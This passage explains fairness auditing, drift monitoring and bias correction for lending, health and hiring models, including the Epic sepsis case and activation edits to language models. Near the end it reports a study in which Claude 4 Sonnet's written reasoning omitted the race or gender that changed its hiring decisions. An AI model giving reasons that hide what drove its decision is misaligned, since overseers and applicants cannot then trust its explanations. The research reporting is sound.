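The lender's table includes how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but a real lender sees repayment only for the 1,840 people it approved. It can calculate selection rates and precision, but not the two error rates, because those also depend on how many of the 8,160 people it refused would have repaid.

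In the example, 200 of the 1,760 people refused in group B were qualified, which made the true positive rate 50%. If only 100 had been qualified, the rate would have been 67%, close to group A's 70%, and if 400 had been, it would have been 33%. The lender's records would be the same in all three cases, so the lender cannot tell from them whether it refuses qualified applicants from group B at a similar rate to those from group A or at more than twice that rate.

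The direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse and see who repays. This costs money and gives only a rough estimate. If the lender approved one in twenty of the refused applicants from group B, it would make 88 extra loans, of which about 78 would go bad. The interval for the true positive rate would still run from roughly 40% to 70%. The lender could also check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those who got another loan were probably better risks than those who didn't.

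Courts have the same problem, because a defendant in jail before trial is unlikely to be arrested for a new crime. To judge the scores, ProPublica had to leave out people without two years of follow-up outside jail, and the defendants whom judges release may differ from those they detain. Hospitals have a related problem. Intensive care made asthma look harmless among pneumonia patients, and although the hospitals knew every patient's outcome, they didn't know what would have happened without that care.

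A paired test can show that a name changes a decision without needing the missing outcomes, but it can't show that the lender's requirements wrongly exclude people who would repay.

### The wrong target

All of these measures compare decisions with a recorded outcome, and they can mislead if that outcome is not what matters. For example, a US health system's algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes this as "competently predicting the wrong thing".

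With COMPAS, the recorded outcome is a new arrest, although courts care about new offences. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 who reoffend, and the police arrest 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. A perfect model would flag only the 400 offenders in each group. An auditor who relied on arrest records would count offenders who escaped arrest as innocent. She would calculate a false positive rate of 6% for the heavily policed group and 21% for the other, and wrongly conclude that the model was unfair to the lightly policed group.

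A model that predicted arrests perfectly would look faultless to the auditor. It would flag 360 people in the heavily policed group and 240 in the other, although equal numbers had reoffended. No calculation on the arrest data could reveal the problem. The auditor would need another source, such as surveys in which people report their own offences, or knowledge of how the police work.

### What auditors can get access to

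Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes three kinds of access in *Auditing AI Behavior*. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and observe outputs, which is the minimum needed to test a model's decisions for bias. White-box access adds the model's weights, code and training procedure. "Outside-the-box" access covers material surrounding the model, such as its training data. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model relies on a misleading target may learn more from outside-the-box access than from the weights.

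The organisation under test usually controls all three. ProPublica got its data because Florida has strong open-records laws, but those laws don't require a private lender to give its data to a newspaper. Internal auditors have better access but a conflict of interest. Diakopoulos suggests that when a product team examines its own system, "evaluation" is a better word than "audit". An external auditor who depends on the company for access may also have to let the company choose what to test.

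Outsiders have mostly tested hiring models directly, through the developers' public interfaces. An employer's screening product adds its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-offs. In the experiment with realistic company details, such additions widened a small gap to 12 points. An auditor of the product therefore needs access to the employer's set-up as well as the developer's model. Without it, she can measure how the model responds to invented applicants under her own instructions, but not how many real applicants the employer has wrongly turned away.

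## Monitoring deployed models, and why it is the usual check

A test before launch shows how a model treats one set of people at one time. Later, different people apply, the economy changes and developers update the model, so a lender whose model passed in January may be turning away qualified people by June. Engineers call such changes drift, and *Emerging algorithmic bias* calls them "fairness drift" when they affect how fairly the model treats different groups. Monitoring means repeating the tests for as long as the model is in use.

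### Recording decisions and comparing inputs

The lender first logs each application's inputs as the model received them, the score, the decision, the date and the model version. Without the version, the lender could not tell whether a jump in refusals came from new kinds of applicants or from a model update. It also needs each applicant's group, which it can store where the model can't access it.

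The first check compares recent inputs with the training data, which the lender can do at once because it needs no outcomes. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

where q is a band's share of the training data and p is its share of recent applicants. Suppose the lender uses three bands for the share of available credit that applicants already use.

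| Credit used | Training data | This month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 30% to 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 70% | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The index is 0.063. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

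The rule ignores the number of applicants. With ten bands and 100 applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.1 about one month in three. With 1,000 applicants, the average is 0.009. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring cycles, also found frequent false alarms below about 200 records. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed thresholds with a statistical test that accounts for the uncertainty. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two periods.

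An index for all applicants can also hide a change in a small group. Suppose group B makes up a fifth of applicants, and the share of its members who use over 70% of their credit rises from 20% to 40%, while the share who use under 30% falls from 50% to 30%. The index is 0.24 for group B alone, but only 0.01 for all applicants.

Even a perfect drift index measures only changes in the inputs. If a large local employer closes, applicants may look the same on paper but default twice as often. Applicants may also change a great deal without affecting the model's accuracy. The lender has to wait for outcomes to find out whether the model is making more mistakes.

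### How long it takes to detect a gap

A hypothetical lender, smaller than the one in the last section, gets 100 qualified applicants a month from group A and 20 from group B. Its model approves 70% of the qualified applicants in A but only 50% of those in B. This example assumes that the lender eventually learns who was qualified, although it could only estimate this for refused applicants.

In one month's data, the margin of error on the gap is about 24 percentage points, so a true gap of 20 points can easily look like chance. The number of qualified applicants from group B that the lender needs is

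(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 / 5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 57

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). The 5 is the number of applicants from A for each one from B. At 20 applicants from B a month, the lender would need about three months to reach 57. If the model approved 60% of group B instead of 50%, the lender would need 221 applicants from B, which would take 11 months.

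During this time, a model with the 20-point gap rejects four more qualified members of group B each month than it would at group A's approval rate, and one with the 10-point gap rejects two more.

| True positive rates | Data needed | Extra refusals in that time | Extra refusals if outcomes take a further year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 3 months | 12 | 60 |
| 70% and 60% | 11 months | 22 | 46 |

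If outcomes were known immediately, the smaller gap would harm more people before anyone detected it, because detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as much data. Loans take months or years to go bad, so the last column is more realistic. Even after this wait, the lender has a one in five chance of missing the gap.

Selection rates give an earlier warning, since the lender knows its own decisions the same day. But a falling selection rate for group B could mean either that the model has become less fair or that fewer of B's applicants are qualified.

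### Why monthly checks cause false alarms

The calculation above assumes that the lender tests once, when it has enough data, but in practice it will test every month. If the model treats both groups equally and the lender tests each month's data separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the lender instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the tests share data and the chance is about 20%. Each extra group or measure raises the chance further. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers begin to ignore alerts or switch them off.

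The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. With 12 looks, the lender could use a significance level of 5%/12, or about 0.4%, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. But it would then need about five months instead of three to detect the 20-point gap. The simulations in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* showed the same trade-off, with far fewer false alarms but often lower sensitivity.

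Sequential tests allow for repeated looks from the start. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one as a game. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets that the model favours group A. Each round compares one qualified applicant from each group and multiplies her money by

1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)

A decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and λ is her stake, which she must choose before seeing the result. With a stake of 0.4, her money grows by 40% if the model approves only the applicant from A, shrinks by 40% if it approves only the applicant from B, and stays the same if it approves or refuses both. When the model is fair, the first two outcomes are equally likely, so she gains nothing on average.

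She raises the alarm if her money ever reaches $20. If the model is fair, the chance of this is at most 1 in 20, however often she checks and however long she plays. If the chance were higher, she could stop at $20 each time and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold would be $100.

A stake of 0.4 is best against the 20-point gap, and with it she reaches $20 after about 75 pairs on average, or nearly four months. Since she doesn't know the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues' method sets each stake from earlier results, which takes somewhat longer. Comparing each applicant from B with several from A would save some time. The method can also allow for a small gap and test only whether the real one is larger, which is useful because a lender's rates are almost never exactly equal.

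Another approach, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), comes from quality control in factories. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends it for subtle, gradual changes. If the lender tolerates a gap of five points, it adds each month's gap minus five to a running total, which never falls below zero. Monthly gaps of nine, eight and ten points bring the total to 4, 7 and 12. The lender sets the alarm level high enough that the total rarely reaches it by chance. With a monthly margin of error of 24 points, this small lender would need a level several times higher than 12.

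Few standard tools include such tests for fairness. Two free toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, check a model once rather than over time, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on a schedule but evaluates each period separately, so it could miss a small gap that persists for months.

### From an alarm to a decision

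An alarm shows that something has changed, and the log helps the lender find out what. Engineers would normally check for faulty data first, such as a supplier that has started sending incomes in thousands. They can then run last year's applications through the current version of the model. If the decisions differ from last year's, an update caused at least part of the change. If they match, the lender has to check whether the applicants have changed, or whether their records now relate differently to repayment.

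Meanwhile, the lender must decide whether to keep using the model. It can restrict the model's use, for example by sending all refusals to a loan officer. It can also go back to an earlier version, retrain the model on recent data or withdraw it. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a hospital sepsis model that users temporarily switched off early in the coronavirus pandemic, after large changes in patients' symptoms and characteristics caused it to raise 43% more alerts.

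A lender should decide in advance how large a gap will lead to which response, because it is easy to find reasons to delay once a gap appears. There is little evidence to guide the choice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists open research questions that include which measures should trigger action and how to check subgroups when outcomes are late or sparse.

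### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of outcome data exposing a failing model involves sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, but Epic kept the formula secret. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

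*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first published independent check of the model. It compared the scores with the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not already received timely antibiotics, so its alerts rarely identified cases that doctors had missed.

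The Michigan team's figures differed from Epic's largely because the two defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic criticised the findings, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

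Doctors had used the model for years without recognising how badly it performed. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from those how a model performs across a population. A doctor who sees one correct alert in eight may think this is normal for such a difficult disease.

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, used an international consensus definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. It also replaced the weighted sum with boosted trees, which are harder to interpret. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits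 at four health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct, with a cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new model was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts to handle. Wong, Currey and colleagues also checked the model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other major differences.

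Using a model can distort the data that people later use to judge it. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and both count towards the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself makes a recorded case of sepsis more likely. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that the effect was small here. But all four hospitals had already used the first version, so the comparison could not show the effect of introducing alerts in the first place.

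### How many models anyone monitors

Many US hospitals now say they check most of their predictive models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their record systems in 2024. Of those hospitals, 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% a year earlier, and 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of them after deployment.

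These figures probably overstate how many hospitals run such checks. Only about half of hospitals responded to the survey, typically through their chief information officer, and nobody verified the answers. 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital checked for bias. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to run the checks. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, although it gives no count. The survey and the guide can both be right if many hospitals count a single check after launch as monitoring.

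US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI systems in 2025 and designated 445 of them "high-impact", which requires the agencies to monitor those systems for harm. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial count based on the government's file, finds that agencies reported established monitoring for 40 of the 445 and monitoring in progress for 87. They left the field blank for the other 318, though some of those systems may still be monitored. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

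Some agencies have since filled in the fields. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported in April 2026 that the Department of Veterans Affairs had done so for its 90 deployed high-impact systems. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updates, and the Department of Energy had reclassified its two deployed systems as not high-impact, which exempted them.

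Neither the hospital survey nor the federal inventory records how many models are monitored over time for each group separately. A hospital can check a model for bias once, track only its overall accuracy after that, and still truthfully report that it both checked the model for bias and monitors it.

### Why organisations rely on monitoring

Organisations that check a model in use usually check its results, partly because many of them cannot see how the model works. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive models had some from the company that supplied their record system, while 50% had built some themselves. A hospital that buys a secret formula still has the scores and its own patients' records, which were all the Michigan team needed. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) adds that a monitor that requires no knowledge of how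 a system works suits trusted third parties, who could check a lender without learning its formula.

The same procedure works for a points card, a neural network or a loan officer, so an organisation can compare them and keep its monitoring system when it replaces the model.

Monitoring also measures harm directly. A bank that studies its scorecard, or the Shapley values for its neural network, has to infer how many qualified people it will turn away. With outcome data, it can count them, and the count includes effects from outside the model, such as loan officers overruling it more often for one group.

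Readable models also need monitoring after deployment. When the economy changes, the risk associated with each point on a scorecard changes, even though the scorecard itself stays the same. Epic's first sepsis model had one of the simplest forms in machine learning, but publishing its weights would not have shown that it missed two thirds of cases.

### Validation or a readable model

Some writers on medicine argue that explaining how a model works matters less than proving that it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and were right to do so because they had good evidence that it worked. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that demanding a model people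 can understand, at the expense of accuracy, holds software to a standard that medicine does not meet. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that post hoc explanations are too unreliable to justify a decision about an individual patient, and that hospitals should insist on thorough validation instead.

In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between a diagnostic tool that is wrong for 2% of patients and gives no reasons, and a doctor who is wrong for 15% but can explain everything. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool, and advise developers to prefer readable models wherever performance allows. But the tool would make 130 fewer mistakes per 1,000 patients, so if those error rates are right, London has the stronger argument.

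London's comparison with aspirin supports using a black-box model that has been tested in something like a drug trial, but few have been. The AUC Epic published for its sepsis model was far too high for patients in Michigan, and hospitals relied on the model for years before anyone outside the company published an evaluation of it.

Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations, but concludes that important decisions need models people can read. The strongest argument for this view is that people can find faults in a readable model before it is used. In the pneumonia project, doctors saw the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death before any hospital had used it. Suppose a hospital had instead relied on monitoring, and treating patients with asthma at home had raised their death rate from 5% to 15%. The hospital would have needed about 53 such patients for an 80% chance of detecting the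 increase, and about eight of them would have died, five more than at the 5% rate.

Reading the model might have helped with sepsis too. One likely reason the first model performed poorly, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, is that it used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who saw antibiotics on a list of the inputs might well have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or detecting that a colleague had already begun to treat it. Epic's secrecy, rather than the model's complexity, prevented this.

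However, reading a model reveals only the errors that the reader recognises. In the experiment with apartment prices, people who could see the model's coefficients were less likely to correct a clearly mistaken prediction. A doctor who checked the sepsis formula might have found every weight sensible without realising that seven out of eight alerts would be false. Reading and monitoring find different errors, and a hospital with a readable model can do both. Choosing a black box means giving up the chance to read the model before deployment, so the choice is easier to justify when the gain in accuracy is large and a trial can limit the damage from unforeseen errors.

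### What monitoring does not reveal

Monitoring does not identify the cause of a problem. Researchers worked out that Epic had chosen a poor target by looking at how it had developed the model, not from the AUC of 0.63. Similarly, a lender that finds a 20-point gap still has to find out whether it comes from postcodes, missing records or the cut-off, which is much quicker with a readable model.

An applicant also can't tell from the lender's error rates whether it decided her own case correctly. If the lender approves 70% of qualified applicants in both groups, she may still be among the 30% it wrongly refuses, perhaps because of a mistake in her record. To find such a mistake, she needs a reason for the refusal that she can check.

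A monitor can only compare groups that somebody has recorded. Suppose a tenth of the qualified applicants in group A are recent immigrants, and the model approves 30% of them but about 74% of the others. The rate for the whole group is still 70%. If the lender records ethnicity but not immigration, it could monitor the model for years and never find this gap. Someone who read the model might notice that it penalises short credit histories and realise that this would affect recent immigrants.

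Finally, somebody has to act on the results. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better one.

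## Correcting a biased model by changing data, targets, thresholds or the surrounding system

Once monitoring reveals a gap between groups, an organisation can change the training data, the training objective, the cut-off, the quantity the model predicts, the trained model, or what people do with its output. The right choice depends on the cause of the gap, and most changes can widen another. The examples below return to the lender with 10,000 applicants, whose model approves 70% of the qualified applicants in group A but 50% of those in group B.

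### Changing the training data

A model may perform badly on a group because its training data included too few members of that group. The face classifiers in the Gender Shades audit, whose accuracy varied by sex and skin colour, might improve with more photographs of the groups they misclassify most often. Improvement is usually slow because estimation error tends to fall with the inverse square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many.

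Collecting more records does not help if the bias comes from how a lender collects them. The lender sees repayment only for people it approved, so each extra year of data mostly adds the kind of applicant the old model already scored highly.

Reweighting keeps the same records but makes some count for more in training. The standard weight for each combination of group and outcome is

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

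Group B makes up 20% of the lender's applicants, 24% of all applicants are qualified, and 4% are both in B and qualified. The weight for qualified members of B is therefore 0.2 × 0.24 / 0.04, or 1.2.

| | Qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Group B | 1.20 | 0.95 |

With these weights, 24% of each group counts as qualified, instead of 25% of A and 20% of B. Group membership alone no longer predicts repayment, so the algorithm gains less accuracy by using a postcode as a proxy for group membership.

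This correction makes sense if the records understate how many members of B would repay, perhaps because loan officers used to record their late payments more strictly. If the records are accurate, the weights distort the predictions. If the model can infer an applicant's group from other inputs, it will estimate about a 56% chance of repayment for a member of B whose true chance is 50%, and about 49% for a similar member of A. The weights also equalise the groups' apparent shares of qualified people rather than their true positive rates, so they may not close the lender's 20-point gap.

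Developers of language models can edit the training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. Before the change, the models were more accurate on sentences that matched a stereotype than on those that contradicted it. The swap narrowed this difference in models of two sizes, but for this kind of edit developers must know in advance which stereotype to look for.

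### Changing the training objective

Training normally looks for the model with the lowest error. With a fairness constraint, it also takes the gap between groups into account, for example by minimising

error + λ × |true positive rate for A − true positive rate for B|

A larger λ means the lender will give up more accuracy to narrow the gap. Its current model is wrong about 1,040 of the 10,000 applicants, an error of 0.104, and has a gap of 0.20. Suppose another model has an error of 0.109 and a gap of 0.05. The algorithm selects the current model when λ is zero, but selects the other when λ is 0.1, because the current model then scores 0.124 and the other 0.114.

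The loss of accuracy can be small, because models with nearly the same error may treat groups very differently. The lender needs to know applicants' groups during training, but the finished model can make decisions without that information. The algorithm can also narrow the gap by approving fewer qualified members of A, which helps nobody in B. The constraint covers only the groups and the measure in the formula. Because the training data include only 400 qualified members of B, a gap that disappears in training may return among new applicants.

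Adversarial training has a similar goal but uses a second model, which is trained to predict a person's gender from the first model's internal numbers. Training penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) compared this with deleting gender cues from candidates' biographies. After adversarial training, all five systems still identified a larger share of the suitable men than of the suitable women, for instance 90% against 69% in the system based on the language model RoBERTa. Deleting the cues narrowed the gap further in almost every case, with similar average performance.

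### Changing the cut-off

The lender can also keep the same model and lower the cut-off for group B until it approves 280 of the group's 400 qualified applicants, which matches group A's rate of 70%. It will then approve more people who default. Suppose the number of unqualified applicants approved in B rises from 40 to 100.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 50% | 70% |
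| Selection rate | 20% | 12% | 19% |
| Precision | 87.5% | 83% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 3.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% |

The gap in true positive rates closes, and the ratio of selection rates rises from 0.60 to 0.95. But approved members of B are now much more likely to default than approved members of A. Of the 140 additional borrowers, 80 repay and 60 default. The lender loses money on them unless the profit on a repaid loan is at least three quarters of the loss on a default. The 60 who default may also have debts and damaged credit records.

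Raising the cut-off for A until its true positive rate falls to 50% would also equalise the rates, but it would turn away another 400 qualified people without approving any more people in B.

If each group has its own cut-off, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their ethnicity or sex. This may be unlawful, even when the purpose is to reduce discrimination. A lower cut-off for everybody avoids that problem, but it raises approvals in both groups and may leave much of the gap between them.

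*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a narrower correction. It estimated how many points protected attributes, such as race or sex, had added to or taken from each applicant's score, and adjusted the score accordingly. The ratio of selection rates between groups improved but did not reach parity, because inputs that measured merit were correlated with the protected attributes.

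### Changing the target

All these corrections assume the model predicts the right target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a model with the wrong target. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

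The team compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score threshold for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. The model did not use race as an input.

The model predicted patients' costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared predictions with recorded costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower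 trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Since less money was spent on equally sick Black patients, an accurate prediction of cost understated their needs.

To estimate how many people this affected, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase came from the simulation and not from a retrained model, although Ragnedda and Ruiu describe it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

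Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models to predict different targets, using the hospital's data and again leaving out race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest risk.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
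| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions was better at finding sick patients than the model trained on total cost, though worse at finding expensive ones. It also selected nearly twice as many Black patients.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training method but changed the target to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This reduction comes from a test, not from a change in patients' care, and the paper describes plans to include such improvements in a future version.

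A health target can also be biased. A count of recorded conditions can understate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor, because they may have undiagnosed conditions. The researchers could check for this in part because they had laboratory results as well as diagnoses. They found the original problem only because they had the model's inputs, scores and target as well as data on patients' later health, a combination that outside auditors seldom get.

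### Editing a readable model

If the problem is how a trained model uses one input, a person can change that directly in an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). Suppose a bank's EBM adds 0.8 to the default-risk score of anyone with a credit history shorter than two years, which counts heavily against recent immigrants. One such applicant's other terms add up to −1.4, so her total is −0.6, a default probability of 35%. The bank refuses her because its limit is 30%.

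If the bank flattens that part of the curve, her score falls to −1.4 and her probability to 20%, so she gets the loan. Applicants with longer histories keep the same scores. Before using the new curve, the bank can recalculate every past decision to see who would have been affected. It must also check any two-input terms that include credit history, because these can carry some of the same penalty.

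The edit is targeted, but it may make the model's predictions less accurate. If people with short histories do default more often, the bank will now underestimate their risk. If the bank instead removes the input and retrains the model, the curves for age or time at the current address may pick up part of the effect. An edit is easiest to justify when experts know that a pattern is misleading, as doctors did with asthma and pneumonia. Edits are harder to justify when many inputs each carry a little information about ethnicity, because the bias doesn't come from any single curve.

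### Editing a language model

A language model has no separate curve for race that can be edited. The simplest correction is to tell it not to discriminate, but this is unreliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested instructions to ignore race and gender, or to estimate what the model would have decided without knowing them. Bias mostly fell, but the answers moved further from those the same models gave when race and gender were actually withheld.

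Karvonen and Marks, whose *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in realistic hiring tests, changed the models' internal numbers instead. They ran each model on invented scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender and averaged the internal numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages, after scaling, gives a direction u along which the model separates the groups. If v is the list of numbers that the model holds at one position in the text, the edit replaces it with

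v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white candidates average 3 on this measure and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every candidate's value to 2 and leaves all other directions unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every position.

They tested the edit on four models with public weights. In one, Mistral Small, company details had widened the gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 points to 11. The edit reduced the gaps in all four models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on résumés without names, where the only remaining cue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or mostly white university.

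General ability declined slightly, with MMLU scores falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points and the smallest model losing the most. A cruder version that set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

Reading a model's stated reasons would not have been enough. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

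An employer that uses a model through a developer's interface usually cannot make this kind of edit, because the edit requires access to the model's internal numbers. The edit is also harder to check than a change to an EBM. The bank can see everything that flattening a curve does, whereas Karvonen and Marks could measure their edit's effects only on the tests they ran. Those tests covered two races and two genders and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

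### Edits that fail or move the bias elsewhere

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Nguyen and Tan edited how models represent race, shortly before Karvonen and Marks did. An edit learned from university admissions also worked on hiring decisions, but it could fail when they reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race outright.

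Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, located a direction in language models that represents how expert a person is. Shifting Llama-3-8B along this direction towards "novice" cut the share of candidates the model would hire from 95% to 41%. They also found that stating a user's race, gender or income could shift models along the direction even when their answers showed no difference between groups. An edit that equalises decisions in one test may therefore leave associations that affect decisions in another.

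An edit can also overcorrect a bias. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) switched off neurons that responded differently to different groups, and the overall bias reversed direction as more were switched off. Retraining may have had a similar effect on some commercial models. In the audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured white candidates, but a 2024 model from the same company favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no clear gap.

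*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) measured the side effects of several corrections and found that reducing one bias can worsen another. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed features associated with stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B. This reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the group a name suggested. But in tasks about education, removing features chosen by the same method increased bias overall. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models towards each of 67 behaviours and found widespread effects on the others. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so a developer cannot rule out side effects because the directions look unrelated.

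Groups that nobody thought to include in a bias correction are at particular risk. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions and human norms selected female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. That training had increased the first two effects about fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty. In the one model family with fully public training data, safety examples that argued for equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race. Karvonen and Marks did not study disability, and there is no reason to expect an edit for race and gender to remove that penalty.

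### Adding human review

An organisation can leave a biased model unchanged and have people check its recommendations. This works only if they know something the model doesn't and are willing to overrule it. In the health programme, doctors saw information about each patient as well as the score, and 19.2% of the patients who entered were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

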